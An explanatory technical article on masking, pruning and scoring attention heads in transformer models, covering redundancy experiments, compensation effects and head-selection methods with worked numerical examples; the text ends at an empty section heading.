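# Masking Whole Attention Heads in Transformers: Effects on Accuracy, Efficiency and Robustness

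## What an attention head is and what masking one does

An attention head is one of several units that run side by side in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Each head carries information from one part of a text to another. Masking a head switches it off by multiplying its whole output by zero. Engineers do this during training to stop a model from relying on a few heads, after training to make the model smaller, and while a finished model runs to save computation or suppress errors. Researchers also mask heads to find out which abilities depend on which heads, as Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) do with Llama and Qwen models in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

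### How a head computes its output

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer of its encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network. Only the attention part moves information between tokens.

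An attention head starts by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes that token's query and computes its dot product with the key of every token it may look at. A large dot product means a good match. The head divides these scores by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The head's result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the whole computation is

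$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 2, 4 and 10. The head outputs the weighted sum, 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2. Real values are vectors, each 64 numbers long in the original Transformer.

Each head has its own matrices and so arrives at its own weights. The original model ran eight heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues joined the eight results end to end and multiplied the long vector by one output matrix. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the same calculation as a sum. Cut the output matrix into one block per head, let each block multiply its own head's result, and add up the products. For a layer with $H$ heads and input $x$,

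$$\text{MHA}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Att}_h(x)$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the result of head $h$ after multiplication by its block of the output matrix. The numbers that come out are identical, but in the sum every head is a separate term, and a separate term is easy to remove.

### The mask and the residual connection

Michel and colleagues put a number $\xi_h$ (the Greek letter xi) in front of each term:

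$$\text{MHA}_\xi(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, this is the ordinary layer. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes head $h$'s contribution and leaves the other terms unchanged, because all heads in a layer take the same input and none uses another's output. The mask does not have to be 0 or 1 while a model is still learning which heads to keep. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) uses a gate that can take any value between the two during training, then sets it to 0 or 1 for testing.

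A masked head leaves no hole in the network, because the layer adds the attention output to its own input instead of putting one in place of the other. This bypass is the residual connection. Leaving aside a normalisation step, which some designs place before the attention and others after the addition, the layer passes on

$$y = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$$

If every $\xi_h$ in a layer is 0, then $y = x$ and the input passes through unchanged. Voita and colleagues point out in a footnote that when all of a layer's heads are removed, the residual connection is the only link to the previous layer.

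However, masking a head can also change the attention weights in later layers, because those layers compute their queries, keys and values from $y$. Masking a head in layer 3, for example, alters the attention weights in layer 4 even when no head in layer 4 is masked. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a two-pass method for holding those weights fixed. The first pass runs the intact model and records all its attention weights. The second pass masks the chosen head and forces the recorded weights on the rest. Masking the head can then still affect later layers through their values, but it no longer changes where they attend.

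### Rescaling what remains

If a layer has four heads that each contribute 1 to the attention sum, the total is 4. Masking one head reduces it to 3, and multiplying by 4/3 restores it to 4. In general, the factor is the number of heads divided by the number left unmasked. It applies only to the attention sum, not to the input that the residual connection carries past it.

This correction applies to head dropout, which switches off randomly chosen heads at each training step but keeps all of them at inference, when the finished model is in use. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) divides the layer's output by the fraction of heads kept, 3/4 in the example, so that its scale in training matches its scale at inference. Otherwise the later layers would be trained on smaller sums than they receive at inference. Ordinary dropout, which zeroes single numbers instead of heads, divides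 by 1 − p, where p is the probability of dropping. The two rules give the same result when the fraction of heads masked equals p. If p is 1/4 but two of the four heads happen to be masked, DropHead multiplies the output by 2, while the ordinary dropout rule would multiply it by 4/3.

Researchers who mask particular heads in a trained model usually don't rescale the sum of the remaining heads. Michel et al. and Bair et al. set the masked head's output to zero and measure the effect. Rescaling is correct on average when heads are picked at random, but it can do harm when they are picked on purpose. Suppose the four heads in the example contributed 2, 1, 1 and 0 instead of equal amounts. Masking the last head leaves the total at the correct value of 4, which rescaling would raise to 5.33. Masking the head that contributes 2 leaves a total of 2, which rescaling would raise only to 2.67. Averaged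 over all four choices of head, the rescaled total is exactly 4.

### Operations that are easy to confuse

Papers use "masking", "dropping" and "ablation" loosely for several different interventions. The table applies these interventions to the head above, which has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, values 2, 4 and 10, and a normal result of 4.2.

| Operation | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the head | The head's whole output becomes 0 | 0 |
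| Masking the third token | Its score becomes −∞ before the softmax; weights become 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 2.75 |
| Dropping the third weight | The weight becomes 0 after the softmax | 2.2, or 2.75 if the other weights are renormalised |
| Replacing the pattern by a uniform one | All three weights become 1/3 | 5.33 |
| Replacing the output by its average | The output becomes a constant computed beforehand | The same number for every text |

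Token masking limits which tokens a head can attend to. Vaswani and colleagues use it in the decoder, the half of their model that writes the translation, to keep each position from attending to later ones. Setting a token's score to −∞ makes the exponential of that score 0, so the softmax distributes the full weight of 1 among the remaining tokens. The head still works, and the model applies the same restriction in training and in use, so token masking is part of the model's design and does not remove heads.

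Dropping attention weights is a training technique. *DropAttention* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2019) zeroes randomly chosen weights, or all the weights on a randomly chosen token, and then divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1, which the usual 1/(1 − p) correction does not guarantee. After renormalisation the arithmetic is the same as for a masked token, which is why 2.75 appears twice in the table. Unlike masking a token, dropping is random and stops when training ends.

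The argument for replacing a head's output with something other than zero is that zero is not a neutral value. If a head outputs roughly 5 for every text, it gives later layers no information about the text, but they were trained with that 5 present and may work less well when it becomes 0. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this case for using the average output, which deletes the information that varies between inputs and preserves what is constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a substitute can do damage. It deletes the head's information about the input, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them a signal that belongs to a different input or fits no input they met in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the head's importance. Their remedy is to search for the constant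 that gives the lowest expected loss. Since that search includes zero, masking with zero can never give a lower expected loss than the best constant, and it may give a much higher one. A big drop in performance after zeroing a head is therefore weaker evidence that the head carried information than it appears. The objection matters less to someone who intends to delete the head, because deletion also leaves a zero unless the engineer adds a constant to compensate.

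Another method replaces only a head's attention weights and keeps its values. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, average a head's weights over a collection of texts and use that fixed pattern for every new text. A uniform pattern, like the one in the table, gives the same weight to every token the head may attend to. In both cases the head still mixes the values of the current text, so its output varies from text to text, but its weights no longer depend on the text's content. Hassid and colleagues point out that a pattern of all zeros would amount to pruning the head. In that case, replacing the pattern has the same effect as masking the head.

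### Masking and deleting

A program that masks a head normally still computes its queries, keys, weights and values, then multiplies the result by zero, so masking doesn't make the model smaller or faster. Saving memory and time requires deleting the head's matrices, which is why Michel and colleagues distinguish "actually pruning", the permanent removal of chosen heads, from "just masking". In the original transformer, a head has four matrices (query, key, value and its block of the output matrix), each with 512 × 64 entries, so deleting it removes 131,072 parameters, an eighth of that layer's attention parameters. The model's outputs are the same whether the head is masked or deleted. An engineer can undo masking by setting $\xi_h$ back to 1, so it is useful for testing a removal before making it.

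The feed-forward network that follows attention has smaller parts that can be removed. In the original model, it takes each token's 512 numbers separately, expands them to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and projects the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers is a feed-forward neuron. Masking a neuron sets its number to 0 for every token. Deleting the neuron removes one column of the expanding matrix, the bias for that column, and one row of the projecting matrix, which together hold 1,025 parameters, compared with 131,072 for a head.

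### Heads that share keys and values

Deleting a head is more complicated in current models. A text-generating model adds one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The program stores these in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip must read all of it at every step. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a severe bottleneck.

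Grouped-query attention divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. The design is the same as multi-query attention, an earlier and more drastic idea, when there is only one group, and the same as ordinary multi-head attention when there are as many groups as query heads. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, where multi-head attention would store 32 of each, so its cache is a quarter of the size. Modern large language models "predominantly adopt" the grouped design, according to *HydraHead* (2026).

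The mask works the same way in grouped-query attention. *TransMLA* (2025) writes the layer's output as a sum over query heads, and each term can have its own $\xi_h$. Deleting a query head, however, removes only its query matrix and its block of the output matrix. The key and value matrices have to stay as long as any other head in the group uses them. In the layer with 32 query heads, deleting three heads out of every group of four would not shrink the cache at all. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, where they fix the attention patterns of selected heads. In a grouped-query Qwen model, they could leave out those heads' query projections but had to keep the shared key and value projections in full.

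### Two kinds of accuracy

Masking a head can change both a model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy is the fraction of unmodified test inputs that the model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the fraction it answers correctly after an attacker has altered those inputs to cause errors, for instance by swapping words for near-synonyms. The alterations must not change the correct answer, because otherwise a changed response might not be an error. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, but only 400 of the same 1,000 after an attacker rewords them, its clean accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 40%.

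Random changes to the text are a milder test than an adversarial attack. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) delete, replace and misspell words while preserving the correct answer, but they don't search for the most harmful change. An attacker does, usually against one particular model. Rewordings that fool the full model may fail against a masked version simply because they were chosen to fool the full one, so a fair comparison runs the attack separately on each. It also reports accuracy both before and after the attack, because a classifier that calls every review positive scores 50% on a balanced test set and no attack can lower that score.

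## Are most heads redundant?

The usual argument that most heads are redundant rests on a narrow test. Researchers mask one head in a trained model and measure its accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, they conclude that the head is redundant, and if this happens for most heads, that an engineer can remove most of them. But the test checks only the final answers to one set of questions, with one head masked at a time, so it doesn't show that the model would work as well with many heads removed at once or on other text.

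The argument goes back to Michel and colleagues, who worded their finding more carefully. They call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performs comparably without it. The qualification matters because removing other heads changes the rest of the model.

### The experiments of 2019

Michel and colleagues tested a large English-to-French transformer with 96 encoder heads, 16 in each of 6 layers. They scored its translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Masking one head at a time changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and the score rose for 4 of those. The largest drop was 0.53 points. They found a similar pattern in the language model BERT after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

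They then kept only the best head in one layer, masked the others in that layer, and left the rest of the model intact. BERT did not lose a significant amount of accuracy whichever layer they reduced. The translation model also lost little for most layers, but reducing the last layer of encoder-decoder attention lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third. Encoder-decoder heads take their queries from the translation in progress and their keys and values from the source sentence, so without them the decoder would have no access to the source sentence.

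These figures somewhat understate the loss, because Michel and colleagues used the same test set to pick the surviving head and to score it. When they picked the head on separate data, the loss in that last layer was 18.89 BLEU, and the loss was significant in half of the translation model's 18 attention layers but still in none of BERT's.

A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), overstates the 2019 finding. It credits that work with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, but the 2019 paper gives 40% for the sentence-pair task and 50–60% for three others. The paper also warns that performance will collapse unless most heads are kept.

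### What the important heads do

If only a few heads matter, researchers should be able to find out what they do. Voita and colleagues tried this in 2019 with models that translate English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads. They ranked the heads by tracing the score of each predicted word back through the network and dividing it among the heads that contributed. They found three roles among the high-ranking heads.

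| Role | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The head's largest weight falls on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time | The largest weight averages more than 0.8 in every such head |
| Syntactic | The head finds the word in a given grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common distance | From a verb to its object: 78%, against 41% for the rule |
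| Rare-word | The head's largest weight falls on the least frequent token in the sentence (no fixed threshold) | One first-layer head does this in 66% of film-subtitle sentences that contain an uncommon token |

When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder with learned gates, heads with positional and syntactic roles were the last to go. Every role was still present with 17 of the 48 heads left. With fewer, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The roles could move because the encoder kept training during pruning. If heads are masked only after training, the remaining heads cannot take over their roles in this way, so pruning with further training can make more heads look redundant than masking alone would.

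### Removable alone, removable together

The effects of masking single heads are not additive. The 96 changes in BLEU that Michel and colleagues list sum to about +2.6, so if the effects were additive, masking every attention head in the encoder would improve the translations. When they removed 80% of the encoder heads, BLEU fell to around 30.

One reason is that several heads can provide the same information. Suppose two heads both pass later layers information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Masking either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the information, but masking both removes it. Testing one head at a time would therefore classify both as redundant, even though the model needs one of them.

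In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), masking each of four first-layer heads alone lowered a model's accuracy on a probe task from 84% to 83%, 81%, 77% and 60%. Masking all four together lowered it to 15%, a drop of 69 points, which is almost twice the sum of the separate drops. Masking four other heads from the same layer made no difference, even when they were masked together, so the number of heads masked does not by itself explain the drop.

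Heads can also interact in the opposite way. If one head uses another's output, masking either one breaks the chain and masking both does no further damage, so their separate effects add up to more than their joint effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found signs of this among induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, allowing a model to continue a repeated passage. In four models, the losses from removing the five strongest induction heads and from removing the rest of their group added up to well over the loss from removing the whole group. In GPT-2-large, by contrast, removing the five strongest destroyed only 3.6% of the ability to continue repeated passages.

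If masking a single head has no effect, the head may therefore be unnecessary, or it may share its job with other heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) masked heads individually in models that answer questions about pictures and found no significant difference for most samples. It concluded that many heads share the job of carrying information from image to text, which is nearly the opposite of most heads being unnecessary. Only masking heads in groups can distinguish the two explanations, and there are too many groups to test them all. A model with 96 heads has 4,560 pairs and about 8 × 10²⁸ subsets.

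### Compensation elsewhere in the network

Even when masking a single head leaves the output unchanged, that head may still have been active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads retrieve the right name from earlier in the sentence. The paper measures success by the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens.

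In Pythia-410M, masking retrieval heads that together contributed 0.80 to this margin raised the margin by 0.07. By the usual test, those heads were redundant or slightly harmful. But masking the same heads while holding the heads that had compensated for them at their normal outputs lowered the margin by 0.73.

Larger models generally compensated for less of the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, masking heads that contributed 0.85 to the margin reduced it by 0.58 even with compensation allowed. The experiment tested only one narrow skill, on sentences built from templates, but it is a reason not to assume that when heads are safe to remove from a small model, similar heads are safe to remove from a large one.

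Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally work against the retrieval heads by lowering the score of a word the model is already about to predict. When the retrieval heads are masked, these heads have less signal to oppose, so they subtract less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such "counterweights" explain self-repair in general. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct answer's score and a later component always subtracts three quarters of whatever the head adds, leaving a net contribution of 0.5. Masking the head removes both the 2 it added and the 1.5 subtracted later, so the score falls by only 0.5, and it looks as if another component had compensated.

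To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal in steps instead of deleting it outright. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components responded linearly, including with the signal at full strength. The response of a backup that switches on in an emergency should instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights. These components were mostly smaller than a head, but in the much smaller GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also responded linearly.

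The distinction matters for pruning because removing a head together with its counterweight loses only the net 0.5, while removing a head together with a true backup loses everything the two supplied. Gupta and colleagues did not settle which kind dominates. When they masked ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 points of recovery. The remaining heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51, and they could include both backups and further counterweights.

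### Redundant on which test?

A head that does nothing for one set of inputs may be essential for another. To check for this, Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head test on a second dataset for each model, using noisy text for the translation model and sentence pairs from unfamiliar genres for BERT. The effects of removing a head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. This is decent evidence that important heads are important in general, but weaker evidence that unimportant heads are unimportant in general, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effects on one dataset account for only a quarter of the variation in the effects on the other. The two datasets for each model also tested the same task.

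A head's importance can vary greatly between tasks. Bair and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those that matter to mathematics. Masking five of them lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 41 percentage points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. Tested on the general benchmarks alone, all five would have seemed redundant. Masking another five heads reduced the model's swearing by 80 points and lowered its performance elsewhere by half a point. When they instead kept the heads specific to a task and masked most of the others, the model did that task poorly, so the heads that had seemed not to matter for the task were necessary as a group.

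A head may also support more than accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model can keep that accuracy after losing heads and still become easier to attack.

### When unimportant heads appear

Some heads become unimportant during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the first two epochs, the BLEU score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

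*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) finds a comparable delay in language models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Masking the heads that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word began to do clear harm at about 1,000 training steps. In the smaller model, one head mattered earlier in training and another later, so a list of unimportant heads made at one stage may be wrong by the next.

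Heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with exactly the heads that their pruned models had kept, and the new models scored lower than the pruned ones. The smallest new model scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 28.9 for its pruned counterpart.

### Large decoder models

The single-head result of 2019 largely holds for decoder-only models, which include most current language models, but there are some drastic exceptions. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 competition mathematics problems. Many removals left accuracy unchanged or raised it, in one case by 16% on the counting and probability questions. That gain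 may overstate the benefit, because it is the best result from dozens of heads on a fraction of the 500 problems, and some removals would appear to help by chance. However, removing one head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues tested only four layers per model, so they may have missed other heads like it.

Bair and colleagues searched all layers and did find others. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking either of two heads in the second layer lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics and by at least 26 on the general benchmarks. With one of them masked, the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning over and over. The effect was far smaller in the 2019 translation encoder, where masking the most important head lowered the score by half a BLEU point.

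Tests that remove many heads at once suggest less redundancy than the BERT results did. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) masked the heads with the smallest outputs, among other criteria, in 14 models. On average they could mask 12% of the heads, with a range of 6% to 21%, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They chose the heads afresh for every input, an advantage over permanent removal because the same head can be idle on one kind of text and active on another. In earlier work they cite on Llama-2-7B, the effect of masking a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

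Long chains of reasoning seem to tolerate even less head removal, at least in small models. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed the least important heads first from four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed near its original level at first, then fell sharply, reaching half that level after the loss of only 12–15% of heads. A plausible reason is that small errors can spread through the many steps of a worked solution, while BERT only had to choose one label. A larger reasoning model in *Thought Anchors* (2025), with 1,920 heads, tolerated more masking. Masking 256 heads lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems only slightly, but masking 512 at random lowered it from 64% to 37%.

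In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent estimates of redundancy, based on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. If a head's gate followed the pressure both times, they counted the head as irrelevant to the task. By this measure, about 64% of heads were irrelevant for syntax and commonsense questions, and 39% for mathematics.

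But when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points, different heads came out as irrelevant. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run. For syntax, fewer than 2% helped in every run. The models contained many different subsets of heads that were each enough for the task, so whether a head is redundant depends on which other heads stay.

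## How to choose which heads to remove

Engineers can't test every possible set of heads, so they usually give each head an importance score and remove the heads with the lowest scores. The main alternative is to put an adjustable gate on each head and let further training close some of the gates.

### The gradient score

The standard score comes from Michel and colleagues, and many later methods either build on it or use it as a baseline. It treats the mask $\xi_h$ as a dial instead of a switch, and measures how fast the loss changes as the dial moves away from 1. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The score is the average size of this slope over a collection of texts $x$:

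$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The layer receives $\xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$ from the head, so the chain rule turns the slope into a dot product between the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3). The dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Masking the head lowers $\xi_h$ by 1, so the loss would rise by 0.1 if the slope stayed constant. The slope usually changes as $\xi_h$ falls, so the score is only a linear estimate of the effect of masking. Computing the score is much faster than masking heads one at a time, because one forward and one backward pass per batch of text give the slopes for all heads, while masking needs a separate run for each head.

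If a head's slope were −0.1 on one text and +0.1 on another, a plain average would be 0, and the head would look irrelevant although it matters on both. Michel and colleagues therefore found it crucial to average absolute values instead. But a head that raises the loss by 0.1 on every text then scores as high as one that lowers it by 0.1, so the method can keep harmful heads.

They also rescale the scores within each layer, dividing each score by the square root of the layer's summed squared scores. In a layer with two heads, scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, as do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another two-head layer. This keeps layers with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also removes any real difference in how much the layers matter.

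Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest gradient scores, without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped sharply. The translation model depended most on its encoder-decoder heads, and removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations. Removing 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder did less damage, with similar results for each. Ranking heads by gradient score gave better results than ranking them by the measured effect of masking each one alone.

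### Why scores go out of date

A small example shows how the score can go wrong. Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and its loss is

$$L = e^{-4(\xi_A+\xi_B)} + 0.01\,(1-\xi_C)$$

An engineer wants to remove two of three heads, A, B and C, whose masks all start at 1. A and B can each substitute for the other, so the loss becomes large only if both are removed. C has a minor, separate function, and removing it raises the loss by 0.01.

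The slopes for A and B are both $4e^{-8}$ in size, so each head scores about 0.0013, while C scores 0.01. An engineer who computes the scores only once removes A and B, and the loss jumps from 0.0003 to 1. If the engineer instead recomputes the scores after removing A, B's score rises to $4e^{-4}$, or about 0.073, because B no longer has a backup. The engineer then removes C, and the loss is only about 0.028, the lowest possible with one head left.

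The score for A was too low from the start, because masking A alone raises the loss by 0.018, about 13 times the straight-line estimate. Masking each head separately would have shown that removing C raises the loss least, which would have avoided the mistake without rescoring. Single-head masking may have done worse in the real experiments because of noise. Michel and colleagues ranked those heads by changes in BLEU or accuracy, and few of the changes in the translation encoder were statistically significant.

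Rescoring can also fail. If the 4 in the formula were 10, B's score after removing A would be only 0.00045, still below C's, and the engineer would again remove both backups. The loss curve would be so flat near $\xi_B = 1$ that its slope there would not reflect the rise in loss at lower values of $\xi_B$.

The 2019 paper describes sorting the heads by score and removing them in order, but it is unclear how often, if at all, the scores were recomputed during its experiments. One later paper describes them as recomputed after each batch of removals, while another lists them among scores computed only once.

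### Learned gates

Voita and colleagues choose which heads to remove through training. They start from a trained translation model, multiply each head's output by a gate $g_h$, and continue training with a penalty for open gates. The L0 norm, the obvious penalty, provides no useful gradient because it counts the nonzero gates, and this count changes only when a gate reaches or leaves 0.

They get around this by making the gates random. For each batch of training text, the program sets each gate in three steps:

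1. It draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose learned parameters $\phi_h$ can push the draws towards either end.
2. It stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. It changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. This is the hard concrete distribution. It gives a gate a real chance of being exactly 0, and that chance changes smoothly with $\phi_h$, so training can adjust it. The penalty is the expected number of gates that are not fully closed:

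$$L_C = \sum_{h}\bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\bigr)$$

For three heads whose gates are open with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the penalty $L_C$ is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5. Training minimises the translation loss plus $\lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Voita and colleagues found that nearly every gate ended up either almost always closed or almost always open, so they could set each one to 0 or 1 at test time.

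Random gates also help when heads back each other up. In the three-head example, the gates would close A and B together on some batches, and the loss on those batches would show the effect of removing both.

On English-to-Russian data from the WMT translation competition, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they removed 44 of 48 and lost 0.25 BLEU. With gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including the decoder's, they kept 75 heads with no loss, 58 with a loss of about 0.2 BLEU, and 26 with a loss of 0.7. Encoder heads were removed first and encoder-decoder heads tended to survive, which agrees with Michel and colleagues' results.

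These figures look much better than the 20% of heads that could be removed from a translation model using the gradient score. But the two experiments used different models and data, and only Voita and colleagues kept training the weights while they pruned.

### Fixing the number of heads in advance

Learned gates give an engineer only indirect control over how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads left in BERT from 30 to 11. No value of $\lambda$, however small, left more than 117 of the 144 heads.

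One method keeps exactly $K$ heads, a number the engineer chooses. It learns a weight for each head, adds random noise to each weight, and selects the $K$ heads with the largest sums. Because the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing heads one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their weights.

Picking the largest number has no useful gradient, so during training the program replaces each pick with a softmax. If $r^{(1)}$ is the list of noisy weights, round $k$ computes

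$$g^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{r^{(k)}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} + \log\bigl(1-g^{(k)}\bigr)$$

and the gates are the sum of $g^{(1)}$ to $g^{(K)}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close each round comes to a clean pick. Suppose the program has to keep two of three heads with noisy weights of 2, 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The first round gives almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. The update then lowers the first head's weight from 2 to about −8, so the second round picks the second head. The gates come out at about 1, 1 and 0, and they always add up to 2.

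Training starts at a higher temperature and gradually lowers it. In a run that kept 12 BERT heads, the chosen set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the training adapted the model to it. When the temperature wasn't lowered, the set never stopped changing.

Li and colleagues tested two versions. One freezes the trained model and learns only the head weights, which allows a direct comparison with the gradient score. With 24 of its 144 heads left, BERT stayed above 70% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the heads were chosen by the learned weights, but fell below 50% when they were chosen by gradient score. With 24 of 72 heads left, a translation model reached more than 20 BLEU with the learned weights and about 0 with the gradient score. Both methods used the same frozen model and about the same amount of computation, so the gap comes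 from the choice of heads. This is good evidence that a trained model can lose more heads than the 2019 figures suggest.

The other version trains the model and the selection together, and did even better. BERT lost 5.5 points of accuracy with only 12 heads left, and the translation model lost 4.2 BLEU with 4 of its 72 heads left. The gates of Voita and colleagues did about as well until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, although Li and colleagues had to add or remove a few heads by hand to reach the same count.

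### Rescoring after every removal

Guo and Sheridan (2026) apply the lesson of the three-head example in *Greedy-Gnorm* by recomputing all scores after each removal. A head's score is the product of the sizes of the gradients with respect to its query, key and value matrices. They use gradients of the size of the model's output rather than of the loss, so the method needs no correct answers, though they note that the loss would also work.

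BERT's accuracy on a financial sentiment task fell from 96.82% to 90.08% with about 20% of its heads left (27 of 144, inferred from the paper's parameter counts). RoBERTa, a larger related model, lost only 1.4 points of accuracy on tweets with 245 of its 384 heads removed (also inferred from parameter counts). ALBERT lost 6.7 points with 3 of its 12 distinct heads removed, because its 12 layers share one set of weights, so each removal disabled a head in every layer.

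Guo and Sheridan's experiments don't show how much of this is due to rescoring. Their method generally did better than random removal and rankings by attention entropy that were computed only once, but they didn't test their own score without rescoring, or the 2019 gradient score with it. They did show that removing one head changes the gradients of others, which is a reason to rescore but doesn't measure the benefit.

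Multiplying the three sizes can also underrate an important head. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the attention scores barely affect the softmax output, so the query and key gradients are close to zero. The product is then close to zero too, even if the value that the head passes on is essential. Many of the positional heads that mattered most in the 2019 translation models concentrated their weight this way.

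Rescoring also takes a lot of computation. Removing 117 heads from BERT requires 117 rounds of backward passes over the calibration data, the sample of text used for scoring.

### Adding attention entropy

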